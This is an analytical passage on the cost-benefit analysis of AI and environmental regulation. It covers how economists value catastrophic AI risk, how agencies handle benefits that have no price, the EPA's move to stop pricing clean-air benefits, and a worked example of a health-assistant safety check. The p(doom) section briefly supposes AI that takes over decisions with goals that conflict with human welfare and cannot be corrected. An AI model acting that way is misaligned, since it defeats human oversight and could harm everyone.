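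Sceptics say that rights-based rules still weigh benefits against harms, only less openly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights if they are necessary and proportionate, and the AI Act bans manipulative AI only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so officials still have to judge how much harm is too much. Defenders can reply that the order of the questions matters. Suppose a system saves ten million taxpayers $1 each by denying 1,000 people a hearing. It passes a cost-benefit test if each hearing is worth less than $10,000. It fails a necessity test if the office could hear those people at a reasonable cost, however many taxpayers gain. The defenders' argument is strong for a refused benefit claim, where a few people suffer a serious loss for a small gain to many. It is weaker for training AI on ordinary conversations, which Zou's respondents would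 accept for a discount of about $3 a month.

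## Catastrophic AI risk in cost-benefit analysis

Some AI researchers fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, either because criminals could use it to make weapons such as engineered viruses, or because people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent outcome, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

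### Why the VSL cannot be scaled up

An analyst could simply multiply such a risk by the value of a statistical life (VSL). By this method, with a VSL of $14.1 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $141,000 per person. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so removing that risk for the whole country would be worth about 20 months of output. Removing a 10% risk would be worth nearly 17 years of output.

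The value of a statistical life (VSL) applies only when the payment for reducing risk is a small part of a person's income. Someone who gives up $40,000 may lose her home, and each further dollar she gives up reduces her welfare more than the last.

Economists allow for this with a utility function, a formula that converts consumption into well-being. In the usual one, a number called θ sets how fast extra money loses value. At θ = 2, a person who has to live on half as much values each extra dollar four times as highly. If she pays out of one year's spending to remove a risk δ, the largest share *s* that she would pay is given by

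*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = δ × *v*

where *v* is the VSL divided by her yearly spending. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so *v* is about 252.

| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Most she would pay from one year's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $141 | $141 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,100 | $11,300 |
| 1 in 100 | $141,000 | $40,100 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,410,000 | $53,900 |

The two methods give similar results for the small risks that agencies usually consider, but diverge at a risk of about 1 in 1,000. A person could pay more in total by spreading the cost over several years, but never more than she has.

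Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) used this approach early in the pandemic in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*. They found that avoiding a 0.44% average risk of death was worth 28% of a year's consumption, and avoiding a 0.81% risk was worth 41%. The second risk is 84% larger, but avoiding it is worth only 46% more.

A roofer who accepts a dangerous job expects his children and his town to outlive him, so his wage does not measure how he values a risk to all of them at once. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that people may tolerate a risk to themselves more readily than an equal risk to humanity. Even with a budget limit, any estimate based on the VSL would then be too low, and wage studies cannot show by how much.

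### How much to spend on prevention

In Jones's model, a society with income *y* divides it between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*, so that *c* + *x* = *y*. It chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here *u*(*c*) is well-being now, δ(*x*) is the risk of extinction that remains after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the rest of people's lives, and β discounts *V*. More spending lowers δ but leaves less to consume.

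For his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, a VSL of $10 million, θ = 2 and a discount rate of about 1% a year. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He gives no weight to people not yet born. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, about $13,400 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

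| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The VSL is $5 million | 8.3 |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

For the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present one and values each member's life at twice an average American's remaining life, which triples the value that extinction would destroy. With the US health department's VSL of $14.1 million and no future people, the result is about 19.5%.

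Below a risk of about 0.24%, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar would do more good elsewhere. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the rest. An official who doesn't know which run describes the real world has to choose one amount for all of them. The 8.1% is not a recommendation for her, because the average of the best amounts is generally not the best single choice.

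The weakest input is the effect of spending on risk. Nobody knows how much safer AI would be if the world spent a year's GDP on it. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and Jones has to guess how risk would change as spending rose from that sum to trillions of dollars. His figures are good evidence that present people's own interests could justify spending far more than $50 million, but poor evidence for 15.8% or any other particular share.

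### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley stay closer to the method of an ordinary regulatory impact analysis (RIA). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and include nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. Using published guesses about each, they estimate that the average American has about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade.

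They then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of dying in one falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which for 330 million people means at least 181,500 expected deaths avoided. At $7 million per death avoided, the bottom of the transport department's range at the time, the benefit is at least $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only their benefits are counted.

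Scaling the VSL introduces little error here, because 0.055 points is only about 1 in 1,800. Accounting for the budget limit lowers the benefit by about 6%. The result depends much more on the assumption that the package cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to consider all the worlds consistent with what we know and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. If the package cut the risk by 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test on their cautious values. On their preferred values (a cut of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are 20 times the costs.

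The $400 billion total also shows little about AI in particular, because at most $10 billion of it is for AI safety and governance and most of the rest is for pandemics.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. Longtermist philosophers hold that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent the lives of enormous numbers of future people. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on this view would have to impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy. Their argument is about what democracies will tolerate, so it leaves open whether future people ought to count.

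### How much risk growth could justify

A rule that slows AI also delays its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked what one-time risk of human extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If θ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. Suppose θ is 2 and people now consume 100 times the minimum at which life is worth nothing to them. They already have 99% of the maximum well-being, so getting richer could not justify more than a 1% chance of extinction.

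Growiec and Prettner calculated such limits for AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They compared a world that grows at 1.75% a year without this AI to one that grows at 30% with it, but where everyone may die at the start. The middle column below lists the highest risks that a planner acting for everybody would accept at a 3% discount rate.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | If people consume 100 times the minimum |
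|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, and their 0.28% appears as 0.0028% in one passage by mistake. They set well-being to zero at the minimum consumption people need to survive. Their figures can be reproduced by assuming that people today consume 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like a yearly income in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar. With a minimum that low, well-being is already close to its upper limit, so growth adds almost nothing. The last column uses the same formulas with a ratio of 100, which makes the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 about 22 times higher. The planner would still refuse a 10% risk, but the claim that only an almost perfectly safe AI is worth building depends heavily on a minimum that few people would choose.

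They also estimate willingness to pay (WTP). Among the cases they consider realistic enough to estimate WTP for, θ = 1 makes growth most attractive. In that case, a planner would permanently give up 87.5% of annual consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With the ratio of 100, this falls only to 77%. To remove two 1% risks, one immediate and one 50 years away, the planner would give up about 52% at a 1% discount rate, 25% at 3% and 18% at 5%.

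These percentages are what people would pay for guaranteed safety, which no available policy provides, so they are not spending targets. Jones's 15.8% is much lower partly because he assumes that spending removes only some of the risk.

Houlden (2024), extending *The A.I. Dilemma*, found that the case for accepting a high risk weakens if the economy can also grow without the dangerous AI. As in any other RIA, the benefit of taking the risk is only what it adds to the baseline.

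### Life years gained as well as risked

Longer lives are a stronger reason to take a risk than higher incomes. Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his whole analysis on this point. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

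(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years and from counting each of them equally. Bostrom gives a formula with discounting, and it can be used to find the highest acceptable risk under the rates that American agencies apply:

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% | 26% |
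| 60 years | 33% | 15% | 9% |

People would also disagree with one another. At 3%, someone with five years to live gains from a launch at any risk below 87%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 34%. A single figure for the whole population does not show this conflict, which Bostrom discusses at length.

He then drops the choice between now and never and asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Without discounting, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

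(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a safe launch (1 in 1,400) and *r* is the speed at which safety work shrinks the remaining risk. About 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, so waiting pays only while another year of work cuts the risk by more than that. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If researchers can halve it every year, the best wait is about two and a half years, and the risk at launch is 3.4%. If they can cut it by only 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months, with the risk still above 18%, because further delay buys so little safety.

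Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He adds that the analysis does not imply any policy by itself.

Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls this a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that living people care about more than their own years of life, including whether the world goes on after them. The objection is a good one, and economists could test it with a survey. Many parents would surely refuse a bet with a 50% chance of living 1,400 years and a 50% chance of everyone dying, even though the bet would raise their life expectancy 17-fold. Bostrom models some aversion to such bets and accepts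 that counting future people could change the answer. In earlier work he argued that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile.

### Whether a rule can rest on such probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and the available ones are opinions. Growiec and Prettner list estimates that run from below 0.01%, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They split the probability into parts:

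*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

where *p*₁ is the chance that such powerful AI arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over important decisions, *p*₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and *p*₄ that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they go wrong. If all four are 50%, the result is 19%. At 30% each it is 5%, and at 70% each it is 45%. A sensible person could hold any of those views.

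A sceptic can therefore object that such estimates are too uncertain to justify a rule. American agencies have to defend their reasoning in court, and a judge would want better evidence than a poll of researchers. Shulman and Thornley reply that analysts can use near misses, statistical models and trends in the technology, and that the estimates need not be accurate, since analysts often need to show only that the risk exceeds some low value. On their most cautious values, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Leaving the risk out of the analysis treats it as zero, which is harder to defend than 1%.

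That reply is convincing for research grants, which are cheap and unlikely to make matters worse. It is less convincing for a rule, because the analyst needs to know how much the rule would change the risk, and researchers' opinions are only about how large the risk is. The stakes are so large that almost any guess at the reduction in risk would justify the rule. At $14.1 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $4.65 quadrillion, so a rule that costs $1 billion passes if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 4.6 million. Nobody could verify so small a change, and an opponent could just as easily claim that the rule raises the risk by the same amount, perhaps by driving work to less careful developers or countries, which is one of the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire. An agency would need evidence about the rule itself, such as tests of whether a required safeguard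 stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in a 2010 essay that governments worried about such a catastrophe should support research into safe AI rather than ban or heavily regulate advanced AI, partly because a ban would not bind other countries. In terms of Jones's model, he expects research spending to lower the risk and prohibition to do little. His argument is weaker for rules that several countries adopt together, or for a country that is home to most of the leading developers.

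Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. An agency that followed this argument would not need to estimate the probability of extinction before acting.

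A precautionary approach would still need some way to decide how strict to be, since precaution alone gives no basis for choosing between a $1 million safety test and a ban. Bostrom would add that delay is also irreversible for the 170,000 people who die every day, some of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. The case for precaution is stronger in one respect, because a government can end a mistaken delay but nobody can reverse an extinction. That advantage shrinks if, as Bostrom fears, a temporary ban becomes permanent.

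## Deciding when some effects have no number

An agency that does not know how much a safety test would reduce the risk of catastrophe still has to decide whether to require the test. Officials face the same problem, with much lower stakes, when a rule would give loan applicants an explanation or keep company staff from reading users' chats. They can describe the effect in words, give a range for its value, calculate how large it would have to be to justify the rule, ask experts, or pay for a study.

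### Ranges and break-even points

A range is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. Suppose a privacy rule costs $50 million a year and analysts think its annual benefits lie between $80 million and $200 million. The benefits exceed the cost at both ends, so a better estimate isn't needed before adopting the rule. If the range runs from $20 million to $200 million, the decision depends on whether the benefits are above $50 million.

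Break-even analysis works backwards from the decision. The analyst takes the costs, subtracts the benefits that have a price, and asks how much the remaining benefits would have to be worth:

break-even value per person = (costs − priced benefits) ÷ people affected

The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 recommends this method. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) discusses an example from the law professor Cass Sunstein, a clean-water rule that costs $200 million. If the rule protects twenty small lakes that few people use, each lake must provide $10 million in benefits for the rule to break even, which seems unlikely. If it protects 200,000 busy lakes and rivers, each must provide $1,000.

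Whether a rule seems worth its cost can depend heavily on whom the analyst counts as affected. California's rules on automated decisions cost a little over a dollar per resident per year. If only 400,000 people a year received a notice that mattered to them, the notice would have to be worth $112 to each of them to cover that cost.

A single break-even figure also cannot show how strict a rule should be. Suppose a basic notice costs $1 per person, a notice with a personal explanation costs $3, and officials are confident that either is worth at least $4. Both pass the break-even test, but the notice with the explanation is the better choice only if the explanation adds more than $2 in value. The analyst should therefore calculate a break-even point for each increase in strictness.

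### Asking experts or collecting data

In expert elicitation, an analyst interviews specialists separately and asks each for a probability distribution instead of a single guess. An expert might give a middle value and a range, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the range and a 5% chance of falling above it. The analyst can then report each expert's answers separately or combine them.

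Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, describe how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the White House Office of Management and Budget followed advice given by the National Academies in 2002 and questioned experts about how strongly fine particles raise the death rate. The EPA used the answers in dozens of analyses. Those experts had years of research to draw on, whereas a similar exercise on existential risk from AI would mostly reveal how much the experts disagree.

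Agencies also say they lack data that they could have collected. Masur and Posner cite a 2013 rule on gluten-free labels, whose benefit the health department could not estimate because nobody knew how much of the food that people with coeliac disease eat carries the label. The department had surveyed shoppers on similar questions before and could have done so again. In the same year, the Department of Homeland Security said it could not estimate how long families spent abroad waiting for a visa decision, though it was making those decisions itself.

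### Whether to guess

The legal scholars Masur and Posner examined all 106 major rules that American agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Agencies gave full figures for both costs and benefits in only two of them. In 48 they gave partial figures for both, and in the other 56 they gave no figure for the costs, the benefits or both. Figures for benefits were missing far more often than figures for costs.

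They would require a number for every effect, even if it is a guess. Their example is a factory chemical that causes cancer in rats at enormous doses. Nobody has studied its effects on people, but some workers complain of headaches. Masks would cost $1 million. An economist who counts only proven benefits would value the masks at zero. An experienced safety official might instead guess that 100 workers will be exposed, that each has a 1% chance of dying of cancer, and that half of them will get ten headaches a year, each of which they would pay $20 to avoid. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million, the benefit is

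100 × 1% × $6 million + 50 × 10 × $20 = $6,010,000

Masur and Posner propose that an agency guess the value of an effect it cannot quantify. The agency would have to publish the guess, label it as one and say how it will check it. After a set period, perhaps five years, it would revise the figure and repeal or amend the rule if the rule no longer passed the cost-benefit test. White House reviewers would defer less to agencies whose guesses keep changing. Masur and Posner call this approach loosely Bayesian, after the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

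Masur and Posner argue that an official who adopts a rule because of its unquantified benefits has already judged that those benefits exceed some sum, so she should state that sum. Leaving an effect out of the total is also a guess, because it values the effect at zero. The economist Robert Hahn did this deliberately when he scored 136 rules, partly to give agencies a reason to find better data. Masur and Posner reply that zero is often the least plausible value. For example, people might use drones to spy on strangers at home. No scientific study could establish the size of that harm, but it is clearly greater than zero.

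Officials may pick guesses that justify what they already want to do. An agency could value a headache at $1,000 or at one cent. Masur and Posner answer that officials rely on hunches anyway, and that critics can attack a hunch more easily once it is published. This is convincing for headaches, because doctors can count them later, but much less so for an explanation to a rejected loan applicant, since no later event will show whether it was worth $5 or $50. The safety official's guess is also useful only because she has seen many other chemicals turn out to be safe or dangerous, and few regulators have such experience with AI.

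Agencies can also repeat a guess without saying it is one. California's official summary based its cybercrime savings on the 12.6% figure from a survey about something else. Masur and Posner's scheme would have helped by requiring the agency to call the figure a guess and plan a test of it.

Masur and Posner consider break-even analysis useless, because anyone who can say that a benefit exceeds the break-even point must already have an estimate in mind. But in their own example, masks are worth their cost if each worker's risk of death is above about 1 in 600. An official needs much less evidence to defend that claim than an estimate of 1 in 100. If she is confident that the risk is well above the break-even point, publishing that point is enough. She needs a full estimate when the risk is close to the break-even point or when she has to compare several options.

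### What American courts have required

American judges seldom require agencies to put a number on an effect. The leading case is *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), about limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power stations. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the limits would cost nearly $10 billion a year, and the EPA valued the cuts in toxic pollutants at $4 million to $6 million and the accompanying cuts in fine particles at $37 billion to $90 billion. The EPA had decided to regulate without considering cost. The Supreme Court ruled that it had to consider cost, because the statute allowed these limits only if they were "appropriate and necessary". But the Court expressly declined to require a formal analysis that put a money value on every advantage and disadvantage.

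The tiny figure for toxic pollutants covered only harm to children whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish while pregnant. The EPA had described other harms, such as damage to the heart and the immune system, without giving them a dollar value. Justice Scalia nevertheless wrote of spending billions for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". The EPA lost for ignoring cost, so a fuller estimate might not have saved the rule, and Masur and Posner go too far in calling the missing values fatal to it. But the case suggests that a small number beside a long description of other harms can be worse than no number, because readers take it for the total.

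Lower courts have mostly given agencies discretion in how they weigh costs and benefits. In 2008 one appeals court overturned a decision by the road safety regulator because the regulator had put no value on reducing greenhouse gases, but Masur and Posner describe such rulings as rare. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit appeals court rejected the idea that the EPA has a general duty to balance quantifiable costs and benefits when it sets renewable fuel rules.

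Some statutes forbid regulators from weighing costs against benefits. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA must set national air-quality standards to protect health, without regard to cost. The current administration asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the 2024 standard for fine particles partly because the EPA had not considered costs, according to ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The court upheld the standard in June.

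Executive Order 12866 is not enforceable in court, so an agency that leaves out a number answers for it to the President. Judges can still overturn a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. An AI regulator can therefore defend a rule whose main benefits have no price if the statute allows it and the agency explains why those benefits justify the costs.

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

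The same latitude lets an agency stop pricing effects that it has priced for decades. In January 2026 the EPA published new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, which power companies and data centres are buying in growing numbers. In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) said it would stop monetising the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone but would still estimate tons of pollution. According to an internal email quoted in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change applies to every proposal from the agency's air office.

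The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It objected especially to its own shortcut of valuing each ton of pollution at a national average, wherever it was released. It added that the estimates become less certain as the air gets cleaner, because more of the claimed benefit comes from places that already meet the legal standard. It said it would study whether to treat those places separately, have outside experts review any new method, and resume putting dollar values on the benefits once it was confident enough in its models.

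The EPA's turbine analysis estimates that owners facing tighter limits would spend about $23 million by 2032 and emit about 1,750 fewer tons of nitrogen oxides, which comes to roughly $13,000 a ton. The true cost per ton is lower because the equipment will keep working after 2032. The analysis lists the illnesses that the pollution can cause, but officials cannot tell from it whether avoiding a ton is worth $13,000. The rule also loosens the limit for some efficient turbines. The EPA counts thirty years of fuel savings for each of those turbines but estimates the extra pollution only to 2032.

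Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reject the EPA's reasons. Hubbell led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits, so he is defending his own work, though several panels of outside scientists had supported its methods. They note that the software already reports a distribution as well as a central value, and that the EPA had published separate estimates from two major studies of death rates. The legal standard is also not a threshold below which air is harmless. When the agency asked experts whether such a threshold exists, nearly all said the evidence did not support one.

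They also object that the EPA reports costs in dollars even though costs are uncertain too. The turbine analysis supports this objection. The EPA had no data on what the cheapest controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the price of a more expensive technology, warned that the result was probably too high, and still reported a total of $19.4 million.

Arnold & Porter's lawyers point out that the Clean Air Act mostly requires the EPA to base limits on what technology can achieve or what is needed to protect health, so the missing dollar values did not determine the turbine limits. A 1973 ruling also excused the agency from a quantified cost-benefit analysis for standards of this type. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetising a health effect does not mean ignoring it. The decision may well be lawful, but an official choosing between two limits still needs to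 know which does more good for the money.

The scientific argument is stronger. In *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, published in The Regulatory Review, Susan Dudley, who directs a centre for regulatory studies at George Washington University, notes that fine particles account for half of the estimated benefits of all federal rules. She finds that hard to believe. The EPA treats toxic particles and ordinary dust alike, and it applies the full value of a statistical life to many old people who would gain little extra life. But she concludes that the agency should publish most-likely estimates with ranges, value years of life, and pay for better research rather than drop the benefits.

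Her conclusion follows from the EPA's complaints, because they are reasons to widen a range. In the earlier example of a county with extra pollution from data centres, valuing life years lowers the total, but not to zero. Similarly, the legal scholar Caroline Cecot argues in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that refusing to monetise a large benefit while costs stay in dollars predictably makes the benefit count for less.

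Outside researchers can supply some of the missing figures. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated in November that repealing federal standards for cars and power stations would add about $780 billion in losses from air pollution. But an estimate from critics has less influence than one in the agency's own analysis, which officials read before they decide. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that environmental groups and the oil and gas industry have both challenged the turbine rule. The environmental groups want the D.C. Circuit to rule that the EPA must consider health when it decides whether a cost per ton is reasonable.

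### The unpriced gains from deregulation

In October 2025, three months before the turbine rule, the office within OMB that reviews agencies' rules, OIRA, issued a memo that covers the unpriced benefits of repealing them. *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* suggests four considerations that agencies can use to support a repeal. The first is the freedom of people and firms to act as they choose. The second is that several repeals together may do more good than the sum of their separate effects, and the memo gives the example of cheaper energy that encourages AI innovation. Agencies can also argue that experience has disproved the original forecasts, or that a repeal resembles a decision not to enforce a rule, which courts seldom question.

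In *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Stawasz argues that the first of these counts the same gain twice. Suppose a repeal lets a million people use a feature of an AI tool that each values at $5. Their consumer surplus rises by $5 million, which already includes the value of their freedom to use the feature. He adds that the second works equally well in reverse, since people who face dirty air, unsafe work and poor medical care may gain more from several protections together than from each alone.

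The double-counting argument is right whenever the original analysis included the lost choice as a cost, but some analyses did not. California's left out useful AI that firms might delay or abandon, so a repeal there could bring a previously uncounted gain, which an analyst should count once.

The memo is more careful about numbers than some of its critics suggest. It tells agencies to quantify effects where possible rather than rely on qualitative grounds alone. It says a rule on pesticide disposal needs figures, while a rule on American flags on wine labels may not. Even freedom should have a number whenever possible. The bias lies in the memo's choice of four considerations, none of which covers the unpriced losses of people the repealed rule protected. If an agency counts an employer's freedom to automate hiring, it should also count the applicant's lost chance to refuse it.

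The EPA's decision fits badly with this advice. Researchers have far better data on deaths from fine particles than on the value of commercial freedom, so an agency that followed the memo's general rule would put a dollar value on the deaths first.

### A worked example: twenty seconds of safety

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would require an AI health assistant, before giving advice, to briefly ask users about warning signs and tell some of them to see a doctor. Every input below is invented except the values of time, life and health, which are the official American values from earlier sections.

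The assistant has 10 million users, who each use it 50 times a year, and the check takes 20 seconds each time. Together they lose about 2.78 million hours a year. The company spends $40 million a year to comply, and the check prevents two deaths.

| Effect | Calculation | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' lost time | 2.78 million hours × $20.27 | −$56.3 million |
| Compliance | | −$40.0 million |
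| Deaths avoided | 2 × $14.1 million | +$28.2 million |
| Net effect so far | | −$68.1 million |

To break even, the check's other benefits must be worth $68.1 million a year, or $6.81 per user. At $726,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), that equals about 94 QALYs, or five minutes of full health per user per year. The analyst can price some of these benefits, such as those to health. Suppose the check spares 800 people a year an illness that would lower their quality of life by 0.1 for six months. This saves 800 × 0.05 = 40 QALYs, worth $29.0 million, so the remaining benefits must be worth $39.1 million a year, or $3.91 per user.

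That $3.91 has to come from effects without a price, such as reassurance or greater trust in the assistant, after officials subtract the harm to people who get tired of the check, stop asking and miss good advice. The next table varies one assumption at a time and shows how the gap changes.

| Assumption changed | Value the unpriced effects must have | Per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | $39.1 million | $3.91 |
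| An hour is worth $14.09 | $21.9 million | $2.19 |
| An hour is worth $24.15 | $49.8 million | $4.98 |
| Lowest official values for deaths and QALYs | $69.5 million | $6.95 |
| Highest official values for deaths and QALYs | $9.3 million | $0.93 |
| Compliance costs $20 million | $19.1 million | $1.91 |
| The check prevents no deaths or illnesses | $96.3 million | $9.63 |
| The check prevents twice as many | None: the rule gains $18.2 million | |
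| The check takes 5 seconds | None: the rule gains $3.2 million | |

Changing the value of time, life or health alone, within its official range, does not reverse the result, so better research on those values would not help with this decision. Changing either the length of the check or the harm it prevents can reverse it. With everything else unchanged, the rule's benefits equal its costs if users lose about six seconds.

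The added time is easy to measure. The company could show the check to a random half of its users for a few weeks and record how much longer they take. The health effect is much harder to measure, because the check prevents a death or illness only about once in 600,000 uses, too rarely for an ordinary trial to detect. Doctors could instead review a sample of conversations to see how often the check catches dangerous advice, and researchers could ask those users what they did next.

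The value of each study depends on how likely it is to change the decision. For example, leaving the unpriced effects aside, officials might see a one in four chance that the check takes 5 seconds and a three in four chance that it takes 20. They would reject the rule without a study, but a study would have a one in four chance of leading them to adopt it, for a gain of $3.2 million a year. The study is therefore worth about $0.8 million a year.

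For the health effect, suppose a panel of experts sees a 25% chance that the check prevents nothing, a 50% chance that it prevents what the example assumes, and a 25% chance that it prevents twice as much. If the check takes 20 seconds, a perfect health study is worth a quarter of $18.2 million, or about $4.5 million a year. If it takes 5 seconds, officials would adopt the rule without a study, so a study would help only by showing that the check prevents nothing. There is a 25% chance of that, and officials would then save $54.1 million a year, so the study is worth $13.5 million a year. The agency should therefore do the cheap timing study first and use its result to decide how much to spend on the health study.

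A bidding survey like the one described earlier for chatbot warnings could price the remaining effects. Before adding its result to the first table, the analyst would have to remove the lost time and any health benefit that users had factored into their bids.

The agency should also consider whether a narrower rule would do better. Suppose questions about symptoms and medicines make up a tenth of all uses but cause 90% of the harm. If the rule required the check only for those questions, users would lose $5.6 million of time instead of $56.3 million, and the health benefits would fall only from $57.2 million to $51.5 million. With the same compliance cost, the narrower rule would have net benefits of $5.9 million a year even if its unpriced effects were worth nothing. To find out whether such a rule is possible, the agency would need to know which questions lead to dangerous answers, which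 the doctors reviewing conversations could record at little extra cost.
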